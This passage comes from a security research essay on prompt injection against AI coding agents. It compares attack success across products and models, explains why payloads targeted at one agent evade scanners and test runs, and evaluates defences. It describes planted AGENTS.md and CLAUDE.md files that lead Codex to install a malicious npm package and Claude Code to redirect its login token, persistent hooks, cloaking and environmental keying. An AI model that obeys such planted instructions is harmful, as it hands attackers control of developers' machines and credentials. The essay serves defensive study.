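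| Product | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model chosen automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 69.1% | 76.8% | 83.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 52.2% | 41.1% | Not an option |

The attack succeeded more often in Cursor than in Copilot, by 17 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 and 36 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini was more vulnerable than Claude in Cursor but less vulnerable in Copilot, so resistance depends on the combination of model and product.

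Liu and colleagues had switched on automatic approval in both products, so approval requests don't explain the gap. The remaining explanations include the system prompts, the tools and the way each harness presented the rule file. The researchers ran each test only once, but each combination had 314 payloads, so chance alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

The measure of success was fairly generous because it included attacks in which the agent ran a relevant command without finishing the job, although a manual check of a sample found that about 90% of the attacks counted as successful were complete. The framing of the payload also mattered. In a smaller test on Cursor with 20 payloads, changes to the surrounding text reduced the number of successes from 19 to none. A well-written generic payload could therefore do much better than a badly written one aimed at the right product.

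#### Four attacks on MCP clients

Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, compared seven MCP clients in November 2025. They put malicious instructions in tool descriptions and classed each result as safe, partial or unsafe. Five of the clients were coding agents:

| Agent | Reading sensitive files | Logging the developer's tool use | Creating a deceptive link | Running a remote script |
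|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Cursor did worst, as it had in AIShellJack. However, the file-reading test targeted Cursor's own MCP configuration file as well as a file of secrets, so the supposedly shared attack was partly fitted to Cursor. The two terminal agents passed the link test because a terminal couldn't hide the address behind other text, so their results don't show whether their models would resist the instruction.

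The agents also used different models. Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Cursor chose among several models, and Cline used both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a Grok model. Claude Code and Continue make a better comparison because both used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Continue refused to read the sensitive files, while Claude Code offered only partial protection.

Some of the differences came from what the harness showed the developer. Cline displayed a tool's parameters clearly, but Cursor hid or truncated them, so a developer might approve a call without seeing that it contained a stolen file. Huang and colleagues don't give success rates over repeated trials, so their table is a useful record of what can go wrong in each product but not a reliable ranking.

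#### Newer versions and newer models

The tool-invocation study shows more clearly what the product contributes, because its 2026 revision tests old and new releases with some of the same models. The attack placed text in both a malicious tool's description and the result the tool returned. The researchers asked each agent to write a maze game and counted how many times in ten attempts it tried to run the attacker's command instead.

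| Agent | Older release, Sonnet 4.5 | Newer release, Sonnet 4.5 | Newer release, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Newer release, Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Windsurf | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Cursor | 10 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 7 | 0 | Not available | 0 |
| Copilot | 2 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, successful attacks on Cursor fell from ten to two and on Claude Code from seven to none, while those on Cline stayed at ten. The model was the same, so the drop probably came from changes to the products. Xie and colleagues explain that newer releases of Cursor and Claude Code initially give the model only the tools' names, not their descriptions, which keeps the first part of the attack out of its context.

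Cline and Windsurf were just as vulnerable as before with Sonnet 4.5, but the attack failed in all ten attempts with Opus 4.7, and also failed with Sonnet 4.6. These results contradict the paper's own conclusion that agents without this redesign remain exposed regardless of the model. Either a resistant model or a safer product can be enough to stop an attack, at least this one.

Ten attempts are too few to show that an attack never works. If the true success rate were 26%, all ten attempts would still fail about 5% of the time. A gap between ten successes and two is much stronger evidence of a real difference than a gap between two and none.

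The study also doesn't isolate the gain from tailoring. Generic payloads adapted from three existing benchmarks almost always failed, but they appeared only in the tool's description, while the researchers' attack also used the tool's result. When the researchers put their own instructions in the description alone, success rates were much lower in most combinations, so at least part of the advantage came from using the result as well. Testing the same two-part attack without the product-specific changes would have shown how much those changes contributed.

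Newer results also show that relying on an old ranking is risky. Huang and colleagues ranked Cursor as the least safe client and Cline among the safest. In the later tool-invocation tests, Cursor was much harder to attack than Cline when both used the same model. The attacks and versions differed, so both results can be correct.

### One file for Codex and another for Claude Code

A case from October 2026 better illustrates fitting in practice because it involved a file on a real user's computer. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, the company Forever Security found an AGENTS.md file in which an attacker had planted instructions for Codex to install a malicious package from npm. Forever Security's software stopped the installation, and nobody knew how the file had reached the computer.

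Websites can save a text file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval. Codex follows an AGENTS.md in that folder only if it trusts the folder, which it does once the user has worked there. When the researchers opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, it changed its own settings and then installed the package. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so later sessions in other projects would also run the attacker's command.

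Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of tests. In most of these tests, the researchers replaced the malicious package with a harmless program that opened a calculator. The wording mattered, because Codex refused a short request to install a package.

The researchers then wrote a CLAUDE.md file to test Claude Code for a similar weakness. They found Claude much harder to fool and ended up with a very different attack. Their file presented a settings change as part of a company's normal network setup. If Claude Code made the change, it would send its requests, including the user's login token, to a server the attacker controlled. Claude Code made the change about half the time.

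The 90% measures how often Codex installed a package, while the 50% measures how often Claude Code redirected its own connection, so the figures don't show that Codex is nearly twice as vulnerable. The attack on Claude Code could steal the token without running a program, and the researchers' code ran in the same session in only about a fifth of tests. Even that figure isn't directly comparable with the Codex result, because the code ran through a helper agent connected to the attacker's server.

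To estimate how much fitting each file to its agent added, the researchers would have had to give each file to the other agent as well. Claude Code sometimes loads AGENTS.md too, so some of the Codex file's instructions might have worked on it, even if the changes to Codex's settings did nothing. Help Net Security also doesn't report how many trials the company ran or which models the agents used.

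Still, the case shows why an attacker might tailor a payload to an agent even if one model isn't generally more obedient than another. Because renaming the file wasn't enough for Claude Code, the researchers had to find a different action that its model would accept and that its settings made harmful.

### When fitting pays

Other attacks need no such changes. The AI Now Institute built its July 2026 exploit for Claude Code, and it worked on Codex without modification. This is strong evidence that the two products can share a weakness, but a demonstration doesn't establish that the exploit succeeds equally often on both.

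The products' models may share the weakness too. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI attributes the exploit to agents' general difficulty separating instructions from data. He adds that more advanced models sometimes noticed inconsistencies in the exploit but ran it anyway. If a payload relies on a problem this general, an attacker may gain little from knowing which product will read it.

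An invented example shows when a targeted payload is worthwhile. Suppose 60% of readers use agent A and 40% use agent B. Payloads fitted to each agent succeed 80% of the time on A and 50% on B, while a generic payload succeeds 50% on both. An agent that follows the wrong branch does nothing harmful. These rates already include *c* and *h*, so only *r*, the probability of choosing the right branch, varies.

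If every agent chose correctly, the targeted payload would succeed with 68% of readers:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68.

Multiplying this by *r* gives the overall rate:

| Payload | Success on A | Success on B | Success across all readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Targeted, right branch every time | 80% | 50% | 68% |
| Targeted, right branch nine times in ten | 72% | 45% | 61% |
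| Targeted, right branch seven times in ten | 56% | 35% | 48% |

The targeted payload does 11 percentage points better than the generic one if the right branch fires 90% of the time, but 2 points worse if it fires 70% of the time. The two are equal when the right branch fires about 74% of the time (*r* = 0.50 / 0.68).

The average hides a difference between the two agents. If *f* is the success rate of the fitted payload and *g* that of the generic one, fitting helps against a particular agent only when

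*r* × *f* > *g*, or *r* > *g* / *f*.

The attacker gains on agent A only if *r*, the rate at which the right branch fires, exceeds 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%. For agent B, the fitted payload is no better than the generic one, so every wrong choice is a loss. If the right branch fires 70% of the time, the attacker gains on A but loses more than that on B.

If the model flagged the list of branches as suspicious and this stopped a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the success rate would fall from 61% to 49%, slightly below the generic payload's. Separate files could come close to the full 68% if the attacker can plant them and each product loads its own.

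The calculation changes when the generic payload can't work on one of the agents, for example because the harmful action depends on a setting that only the other product has. Then *g* is zero for that agent, so even a fitted payload that often fails to reach that agent adds some successes. AgentHopper was close to this case.

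## Why targeted payloads are harder to detect

A targeted payload that succeeds no more often than a generic one may still be worth the trouble if it goes unnoticed for longer. The argument that it would has three premises:

1. A detector can judge only the content it receives, or what an agent does with that content in a test.
2. A targeted payload can keep its harmful part from every reader except the target.
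3. Testers seldom use the target's exact product, version and permission settings.

If all three are true, the test finds nothing and the content passes. The first is hard to dispute. Whether the other two are true depends on where the attacker's choice takes place and on whether the detector is a scanner or a test run. A scanner reads content without acting on it, while a test run gives the content to a working agent in a sandbox and records what the agent does.

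| Where the choice takes place | What a scanner can read | What a test run can trigger |
|---|---|---|
| In the model, from one text | Every branch | The branch for the agent under test |
| In files on the developer's machine | Every file, if it opens every folder | The files that the tested product loads |
| On a remote server | The version that the server sends to the scanner | The version that the server sends to that agent |

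A test run can therefore miss a targeted payload in all three cases. A scanner can also miss a payload delivered by a remote server, but it can read all of a plain list of instructions for different agents.

Three large studies from 2026 are relevant to the argument: a survey of the web, a survey of MCP servers and a benchmark of malicious skills. None of them compared targeted payloads with untargeted ones, so they can show where detectors might miss a payload but not how often they miss it because it is targeted.

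### Content that only the target receives

Even a good scanner will find nothing harmful if the server sends it the ordinary version of a page. Zychlinski notes that some cloaked sites recognise scanners by the network addresses of security companies.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched pages at 1.2 billion web addresses for planted instructions. The pages came from about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of pages gathered by an automated crawler. The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and found 27,860 matches. They checked these, partly by hand, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample.

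The researchers acknowledge that Common Crawl would not capture instructions that a site shows only to particular AI agents. Their count therefore does not show how many sites do this. They call it a lower bound for this reason and because their search phrases could miss disguised text and text in other languages.

One step in the study came close to testing for cloaking. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues used an automated browser to reopen the pages that had instructions in their displayed content, and 1,583 of 4,608 injections were missing. The owners might have removed them, or the sites might have shown the automated browser something else, so the researchers reloaded pages in an ordinary browser and checked them by hand. This could reveal sites that serve different content to automated browsers than to people, but not sites that serve different content to Claude Code than to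 Cursor, because the researchers didn't load the pages with either agent.

The targeting that the crawler did record was crude. Of the 4,093 injections meant to protect a site's content or personal data, 987 explicitly addressed AI systems, for example by applying only if the reader was a language model. A few sites put instructions in headers named after ChatGPT or OpenAI, and each name accounted for 19 of the 7,887 header injections. Any visitor, including the crawler, received these headers, so the targeting did not hide them. The study sorted intended readers into five groups, including data scrapers and customer support agents, but had no group for coding agents.

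Another web study confirms that the type of visitor affects what a survey records. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) compared AI agents with other automated visitors and with people, and found that the agents encountered more tracking by outside companies, some of it absent from human visits. Sites also refused the agents less often, although a modified automation tool had a largely similar refusal rate. The study measured tracking rather than planted instructions, but it suggests that a surveyor who imitates an agent can obtain some of what the agent would receive.

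#### Repeating a request without changing the visitor

MCP servers can give different responses at different times, as well as to different clients. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested publicly reachable servers for changes over time. Its program, Corvus, requests a server's list of tools, records their names and input formats, and requests the list again after 30 seconds or after using one of the tools. It reports any change that the server did not announce.

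This can catch a server that behaves well at first and alters its tools later in the session. However, Padilla does not describe Corvus connecting under the name of Claude Code, Cursor or any other product and comparing the responses. A server that reserved its payload for one of those names could send Corvus the same harmless list twice. Padilla also excludes attacks on the connecting agent from the study's scope, although some of his tests check tool descriptions for suspicious instructions.

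The survey confirmed 640 servers in July 2026 and fully tested 414. The other 226 went offline, gave malformed answers or rejected every request. Most probably failed for ordinary reasons, but the group could also include servers that answer only selected clients. Padilla says he cannot estimate how much leaving these servers out affected the results.

If a server relies on the name that the client declares, a tester could easily add the missing comparison by connecting once under each of eight product names and comparing the responses. The test would be less reliable against a server that also checks network addresses or behaviour, because the tester would have to imitate those too. The second premise therefore holds for remote servers unless the tester can successfully imitate the targeted agent.

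### Content that anyone can read

Planting separate files for each product, as Miasma did, hides the payload only from people and programs that don't check every product's files. A developer who uses Cursor may never open the folder for Claude Code, and a security check built into one product may examine only the files that product loads. But all the files are in the project, so a scanner can open each of them regardless of which agents are installed.

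An attacker can make detection harder by having a program write the files later, as Hades did. Until the program runs, a scanner can examine only the program, which may be encrypted.

When a payload lists its instructions in plain text, a scanner can see every branch. The product names are also a warning sign that a generic payload would not have. This kind of targeting may therefore make a payload easier to detect.

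Legitimate documents also name particular coding agents, so the names alone don't prove an attack. A tool's installation guide may give separate instructions for Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot because each keeps its settings in a different place. To tell such a guide from a payload, a scanner has to check whether the instructions fit the document's stated purpose, and current scanners do this unevenly.

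#### How well scanners judge malicious skills

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested skill scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The researchers collected 703 of the malicious skills from public sources and generated nearly all the rest to cover kinds of attack that were rare or absent in the collected set. The table compares recall, the share of malicious skills that a scanner flags, on the full set and on the 703 collected skills. The range for Sentry's scanner is calculated from its results for separate types of attack.

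| Scanner | Recall on the full set | Recall on collected skills | False alarms on 4,000 harmless skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 98.4% | 92% to 96% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 |

The scanners with the highest recall also raised many false alarms. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984 in a public registry, or about 2%. If that proportion were typical and Sentry's scanner performed as it did on the benchmark, only about one in thirteen of its warnings would be correct. The real figure could be better, because the benchmark's harmless skills were among the most downloaded, which Guo and colleagues consider an especially demanding test. But a reviewer who gets twelve false alarms for each correct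 warning may start dismissing warnings, and could then let a visible payload through.

A scanner's score can depend heavily on the test set. VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs, ranked ninth of twelve scanner configurations by recall on the full set but did well on the collected skills. About 87% of the collected skills delivered malware, usually by requiring a fake program, and VirusTotal caught 99% of these. It caught at most 17% of each of the next three most common attack types.

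The scanners from Sentry and Cisco did well on both test sets, but VirusTotal and Snyk rose sharply from one set to the other, while AI-Infra-Guard fell. Guo and colleagues overstate this difference when they conclude that the two sets rank the scanners almost in opposite order. Still, a scanner's good score on one collection of attacks is weak evidence that it will detect a different kind.

The benchmark classifies attacks by the harmful behaviour, by whether they use code, instructions or both, and by where the attacker inserts them, but not by the agent they target. Its published figures therefore wouldn't show whether a scanner's recall differs between payloads for Cursor and payloads for Claude Code. Most scanners were also worse at recognising harmful instructions than harmful code, which is a problem if the attack consists of a list of instructions.

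The collected skills included at least one payload for a particular product. A skill called project-init added a hook to Claude Code's settings that fetched and ran the attacker's code at the start of every later session. A scanner could read the command that added the hook, but a test run that ended after one session would record the change to the settings file and not what the hook did later.

### Running the content in an agent

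A test run can reveal what an instruction leads to, however innocent the wording, but it tests only one agent at a time. MalSkillBench shows how this limit can shape the evidence. To check that their generated skills worked, Guo and colleagues ran each one for up to six minutes in a sandbox with a single agent, OpenCode. They kept the 3,214 that passed and discarded 543.

A generated skill with code that acted only under Claude Code would probably have done nothing in OpenCode, and the researchers would have discarded it as a failed attack. The benchmark's procedure for confirming attacks is therefore likely to exclude the payloads that a single-agent test would miss. This doesn't apply to the 703 collected skills, which two researchers checked by reading them.

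#### A search across eight agents

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of agents matters. A payload targets one of eight agents, each equally likely to be the target, and the targeted agent follows the instructions meant for it half the time. The other seven do nothing harmful. A tester picks two of the eight agents and runs the content three times on each.

The chance that the target is one of the two is 2/8, or 25%. If it is, the chance that at least one of three runs triggers the payload is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The overall chance of finding the payload is therefore 25% × 87.5%, or about 22%.

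In general, if the tester tries *k* of *n* equally likely agents, runs each one *m* times, and the target follows its branch with probability *s*, the chance of finding the payload is

(*k* / *n*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*).

| Agents tested | Runs on each | Total runs | Chance of finding the payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 12% |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 22% |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 37.5% |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 8 | 3 | 24 | 87.5% |

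A generic payload that works half the time on every agent would have a 98% chance of working at least once in six runs, whichever agents the tester chose. Targeting lowers that chance to 22% if the tester uses two agents. More runs on the same two agents can't raise it above 25%, so a tester with a small budget does better to try more agents than to repeat each test.

#### When a few agents have most of the users

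The tester's job may be easier than the example suggests, because some agents are more popular than others. If two of the eight agents had 70% of the users and attackers chose targets in proportion to their popularity, six runs on those two would find the payload 61% of the time.

An attacker could avoid those two agents but would then reach fewer people. If the other six shared the remaining 30% of users equally, a payload for one of them could affect at most 5% of all users. The third premise is therefore weak for mass attacks on popular products. It is stronger for an attack on one company whose developers use an uncommon agent, because that attacker doesn't need many victims.

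Testing all eight agents may still not be enough, because a payload can also depend on the model, the version or the permission settings. With three models, four versions and two permission settings for each agent, there would be 192 combinations:

8 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 192.

Running each combination three times would take 576 runs for a single piece of content.

Guo and colleagues cite more than 500 new skills a day on major platforms. If each run took the full six minutes allowed in their sandbox, testing 500 skills 24 times each would take 1,200 hours of computing a day, or 50 sandboxes running around the clock. Testing each skill 576 times would take 1,200 sandboxes. A large company that runs a registry could afford 24 runs per skill and perhaps 576, but a volunteer who maintains a single project could not afford either.

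Testers can leave out many of these combinations. If approval requests are off in the sandbox, any harmful action the model proposes can go ahead, so the stricter setting often needs no separate test. Scanning for product names and settings folders can also suggest which agents to try first. These shortcuts work best when the attacker's choice of target is visible in the content. They help little with a remote server, which may detect the test environment and withhold the payload from all 576 runs.

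### Malware that runs only on a chosen machine

Conventional malware has posed a similar problem for years. *Execution Guardrails* (2019), an entry in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes malware that checks for an expected value, such as a file or network address, and continues only if it finds it. Mini Shai-Hulud, a recent worm from the same family as Miasma, stops on devices set to certain languages and wipes devices it identifies as being in Iran or Israel. It treats victims differently, as a payload with several branches does, but ordinary code determines what happens to each one.

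Servers can make such checks too. According to MITRE, the attackers behind the Contagious Interview campaign set up servers to examine a visitor's location, request headers and computing environment before delivering a payload. The campaign has distributed malware through malicious npm packages meant for developers, so it is a closer precedent for remote selection than search engine cloaking, although it used conventional malware rather than instructions for a coding agent.

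Environmental keying, listed under MITRE's *Execution Guardrails*, gives the attacker stronger protection. The attacker encrypts the payload with a key derived from something specific to the target. The hacking group APT41, for example, has derived a key partly from the serial number of an infected computer's storage volume. A program on the right machine can derive the key and decrypt the payload, but a researcher who has only the file may be unable to read it.

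Encryption can't fully hide planted instructions, because the model has to be able to read them. An attacker could have the agent start an encrypted program, but the agent's name would make a poor key, because an analyst who suspected this could try every well-known product in moments. The serial number of a developer's computer would be much harder to guess because it has far more possible values, but using it as the key would target a person or company instead of an agent.

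MITRE also distinguishes these checks from sandbox evasion, where malware looks for signs of a test environment and runs if it finds none. Hiding those signs can be enough to get such malware to run, but a tester who wants to trigger a payload meant for one agent has to supply that agent or a convincing imitation.

MITRE advises defenders not to block malware's check for its intended target, because the check may protect people the attacker did not mean to harm. Similarly, a condition that limits a payload to Claude Code protects Cursor users. MITRE recommends stopping the attacker's tools before the check runs or detecting the harmful behaviour that follows.

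### Averages, failed reproductions and partial fixes

Defenders can underestimate a targeted payload even after it has been found, because researchers often report an average success rate across many agents. If a payload succeeds 80% of the time against one of eight agents and never against the rest, its average is only 10%. Someone using that average to decide which threats to address first might rank it below a generic payload that succeeds 15% of the time against every agent, although the targeted payload is much more dangerous to users of the vulnerable agent.

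The web survey contains a milder example from real data. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of the injections they had found. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. For small models that received the page as plain text, the rate was 8%, five times the average. The rates differed by model and page format, not by coding agent, and most of the injections were simple. Even so, the overall average would understate the risk for someone running a small model on plain text.

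Targeting also makes it harder for a second laboratory to confirm a report. If the report doesn't name the affected agent, and the laboratory picks one of the eight in the earlier example at random and runs it three times, it has only an 11% chance of triggering the payload. It might reject an accurate report as a false alarm. Even with the right agent, it would see nothing 12.5% of the time. A useful report therefore has to record the product, version, model and permission settings. For a remote server, it also has to record the name that the client declared and the time of the visit.

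Evidence on remote servers can also disappear. In Padilla's survey, 193 of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July were unreachable three days later. He attributes most of these losses to short-lived test deployments and similar causes. Still, a second laboratory trying to reproduce a report could not tell whether the report was wrong, the server had gone offline for an ordinary reason, or the attacker had moved it.

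A vendor's fix can also give a false sense of safety. AWS fixed the flaw behind AgentHopper's Amazon Q branch almost four weeks before Microsoft fixed the one behind the Copilot branch. If an attacker had released the same payload before either fix, it could have kept working on Copilot during those weeks.

A vendor that investigates a targeted payload may reproduce only the branch for its own product. After the fix, the vendor finds nothing harmful when it tests that product again, and it may close the case while the branches for other agents still work. Similarly, a developer who deletes only the planted file for their own agent leaves colleagues who use other agents exposed to the remaining files. A generic payload can also keep working on other products after one vendor's fix if they share the weakness it exploits, but in that case the vendor has reproduced the same attack that threatens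 them, and a warning to their vendors can describe it directly.

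## Which defences still work when the payload is targeted

When judging a defence against targeted payloads, it helps to ask whether the defender must know in advance which agent the attacker chose. Testing one agent or fixing one product works only if the attacker chose that one. Other defences make every planted instruction less likely to work, or limit the damage whichever agent is targeted.

### Recognising the payload

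#### Text filters

A text filter checks material before the model reads it and blocks anything that looks like an attack. The defender doesn't need to know which agent the attacker is targeting, but the filter has to receive the same text as that agent. A filter in a public registry may get the harmless version of a cloaked page. Cloaking alone can't hide the payload from a filter in the developer's own harness, because that filter checks each page and tool result the server sends to the agent.

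Recognising the payload is difficult. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters on coding agents running six different models. Without a defence, the agents carried out 67.4% of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, a separate model that classifies requests, reduced this to 42.7%. Prompt Guard 2 blocked almost all requests written in a familiar jailbreak template but made no difference to plainly worded ones.

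A filter also protects only the channels it checks. If it checks the developer's requests but not tool results, a payload in a tool result reaches the model unfiltered.

#### Security instructions in the system prompt

SkillShield, Wu and colleagues' own defence, adds security instructions to the system prompt. A language model writes detection rules from known attacks, or analyses recordings of an undefended agent to identify why it followed an attack. The model then combines the rules into a document of at most 10,000 characters. The harness loads this document when the session starts, so it is still in the agent's context when the agent later reads a README or a tool result.

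The document's length is fixed, so covering more kinds of attack leaves less room for each. Wu and colleagues compared one document covering all 27 kinds of harmful action in their benchmark with documents covering a group of related kinds or a single kind.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, rules from known attacks | Attacks that succeeded, rules from recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| One document for every kind of attack | 43.6% | 40.1% |
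| A document for the right group | 36.2% | 35.4% |
| A document for the exact kind | 14.5% | 10.1% |

The last row has by far the best result, but achieving it requires the defender to know the kind of attack before the session begins. One branch of a targeted payload might change a setting while another uploads a file, so the defender can need to know in advance which branch will run. Rules written from known attacks do about 29 percentage points worse when the defender doesn't know the kind of attack.

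A document that covers only one group of attacks can also do worse than a general one if the defender guesses the group wrong. On one model, DeepSeek V3.2, attacks outside the group the document covered succeeded 44.8% of the time, compared with 34.1% for the document that covered everything. A defender who can't predict the attack is therefore better off with the general document.

Part of the loss comes from the way SkillShield combines its rules. Simply joining the documents for single kinds of attack and cutting the result to the same length lowered the success rate for a group from 36.2% to 26.5%.

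Wu and colleagues tested harmful tasks presented as ordinary requests, and they make no separate claim about instructions planted in project files. Rewording also weakened the protection, so much that the general document did worse than Llama Guard 3. The defence seems to disrupt normal work only slightly. With rules from known attacks, the agents refused on average no more than 0.14% of 731 legitimate programming tasks, although the researchers didn't check whether the agents could still complete them.

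#### Training the model to resist

Training can make a model less likely to follow any planted instruction, whichever product the instruction names. The main evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes results for Claude Opus 5 and its rivals on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan:

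| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

Single attack attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios, though Anthropic's claim of near immunity is about its own software.

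Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Anthropic ran its agent safety tests in Claude Code and computer use settings without the extra safeguards it applies in production. The card also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some situations, and that it refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. This matters for attacks like the one on Nx, where malware gave the agent its task directly.

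Test conditions can greatly change how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, even without safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A zero success rate in a coding test is therefore weak evidence that a coding agent will resist attacks when it also operates a browser.

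Models may also behave differently when a task looks like a test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the output of Mythos 5.2 mentioned the possibility of a test more often than that of other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Even a very low success rate leaves some victims. If 1,000 agents each read once a payload that succeeds 0.2% of the time, the attacker can expect two successes. An attack written for one product may also do far better than the benchmark average. Willison (2026) reports that Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier that reviews its actions, and that Rehberger claims it works 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the compromise and issued a command to stop the malicious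 program, but auto mode blocked it.

Training protects only the agents that run the trained model. If a team uses three products, an attacker can write the payload for the one with the least resistant model.

### Making the payload reveal itself

#### Running a task with and without the suspect skill

SkillSentry, which Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSentry*, presented in August, tests a skill before anyone installs it:

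1. A language model reads the skill's description and lists what the skill needs to do for its advertised purpose.
2. It searches the skill's instructions and code for anything that might go further, and notes what could trigger it.
3. It builds two simulated environments. One contains only what the task requires, and the other also contains a decoy, such as a fake credential, that might trigger the hidden behaviour.
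4. An agent performs the same task in both environments, once with the skill and once without it.
5. A checker looks for completed effects that occurred only with the skill and that its advertised purpose doesn't require.

One skill claimed to delete temporary files only after the user confirmed. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and ran the task without confirming. The files disappeared only when the skill was active. A scanner that read the skill without running it had treated this claim as true.

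On MalSkillBench, the benchmark by Guo and colleagues, SkillSentry caught 94.7% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless ones. If 2% of skills in a registry were malicious, a little under half of SkillSentry's warnings would be correct, compared with about one in thirteen from Sentry's scanner, a different tool. Skill Vetter, a scanner that uses a language model, did slightly better overall than SkillSentry on MalSkillBench when it ran in the OpenClaw harness, but its performance collapsed when attackers disguised their skills.

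SkillSentry works much better when it can read the trigger in the skill. When Li and colleagues removed its source analysis and ran only the tests, SkillSentry caught 4% of malicious skills on MalSkillBench and 8% on another benchmark. If a skill's code checks for Claude Code's settings folder, for example, SkillSentry can create that folder in the test environment, so the defender doesn't have to guess the target.

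Other conditions are harder to test. SkillSentry uses the same agent for all four runs, so an instruction addressed to Cursor might do nothing if the test agent has a different name. A tester could try changing the name in the agent's system prompt, but Li and colleagues don't report doing so. If the skill downloads its payload, its code may contain only the payload's address, and a simulated server can't return what the real one would send to a particular agent.

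When SkillSentry identifies a behaviour that needs testing but can't test it, it returns "unresolved" instead of marking the skill as safe. A registry could hold such skills for human review.

In the slowest of three tests, the method took about two minutes and about 188,000 input tokens per skill. At that speed, one machine could check 500 new skills in about 17 hours. This takes much less computation than running every skill repeatedly in eight agents, but it covers fewer of the conditions an attacker might use.

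#### Comparing answers across identities

A tester can send the same request to a web page or an MCP server under several agent names and compare the answers. Ordinary pages also change between visits, so the tester should make each request at least twice under each name. Differences between visits under the same name are probably harmless, but any that appear only when the name changes deserve a closer look.

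The comparison takes 16 requests, two for each of eight names, and doesn't require a model to act on anything. The tester doesn't need to know which agent the attacker chose, as long as it is one of the eight. For an MCP server, the test should include the results of tool calls as well as the list of tools.

A server may answer clients differently for harmless reasons, such as sending agents a shorter page or working around a fault in one client. Identical answers can still contain an attack, because every client receives the same text if the payload is generic or if it lists separate instructions for each agent. A server that checks more than the client's declared name may also detect the test.

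A company can avoid some of the difficulty of imitating an agent by recording what its developers' agents receive, since these already have the right identity, behaviour and network address. It can then request the same material under a different identity and compare the response with the recording. The recording may contain the payload even if the server never sends it again.

### Hiding which agent is asking

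A vendor could make its agent harder to identify by replacing the product's name in the User-Agent header with a generic one and leaving the client name out of MCP requests, which the protocol's July 2026 revision allows. It could also answer searches from its own index, as Codex normally does.

Some clues would remain, such as the optional features that an MCP client must declare and how long it waits for a slow answer. Random delays help only until the attacker retrains the classifier on delayed sessions.

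Removing the product's name from the system prompt would affect payloads that list a branch for each agent, but not always in the defender's favour. A model without a name may adopt one from the list, and the names of its tools may still reveal the product. Payloads placed in separate files for each agent would work as before.

Legitimate services would lose useful information. Site owners could no longer block one agent or send it a simpler page, and the developer of an MCP server couldn't easily tell which product was causing errors. Investigators would lose a useful entry in the server's logs.

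The benefit of hiding an agent's identity is also limited, because the attacker can fall back on a generic payload. In the earlier example with two agents, the targeted payload beat the generic one by at most 18 percentage points, so hiding identity could remove no more than that. It would help more where no generic payload works, as when AgentHopper changes the settings of particular products.

### Limiting what any branch can do

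A hook can run before the model reads anything, so security instructions, model training and filters that check only the model's input can't stop it. Defences outside the model can still limit what the hook changes, reads or sends, and they apply in the same way to commands the model proposes. Each of these defences acts at a different step of an attack.

| Step of the attack | Defence that can stop it |
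|---|---|
| The project's own settings start a program | Centrally managed settings |
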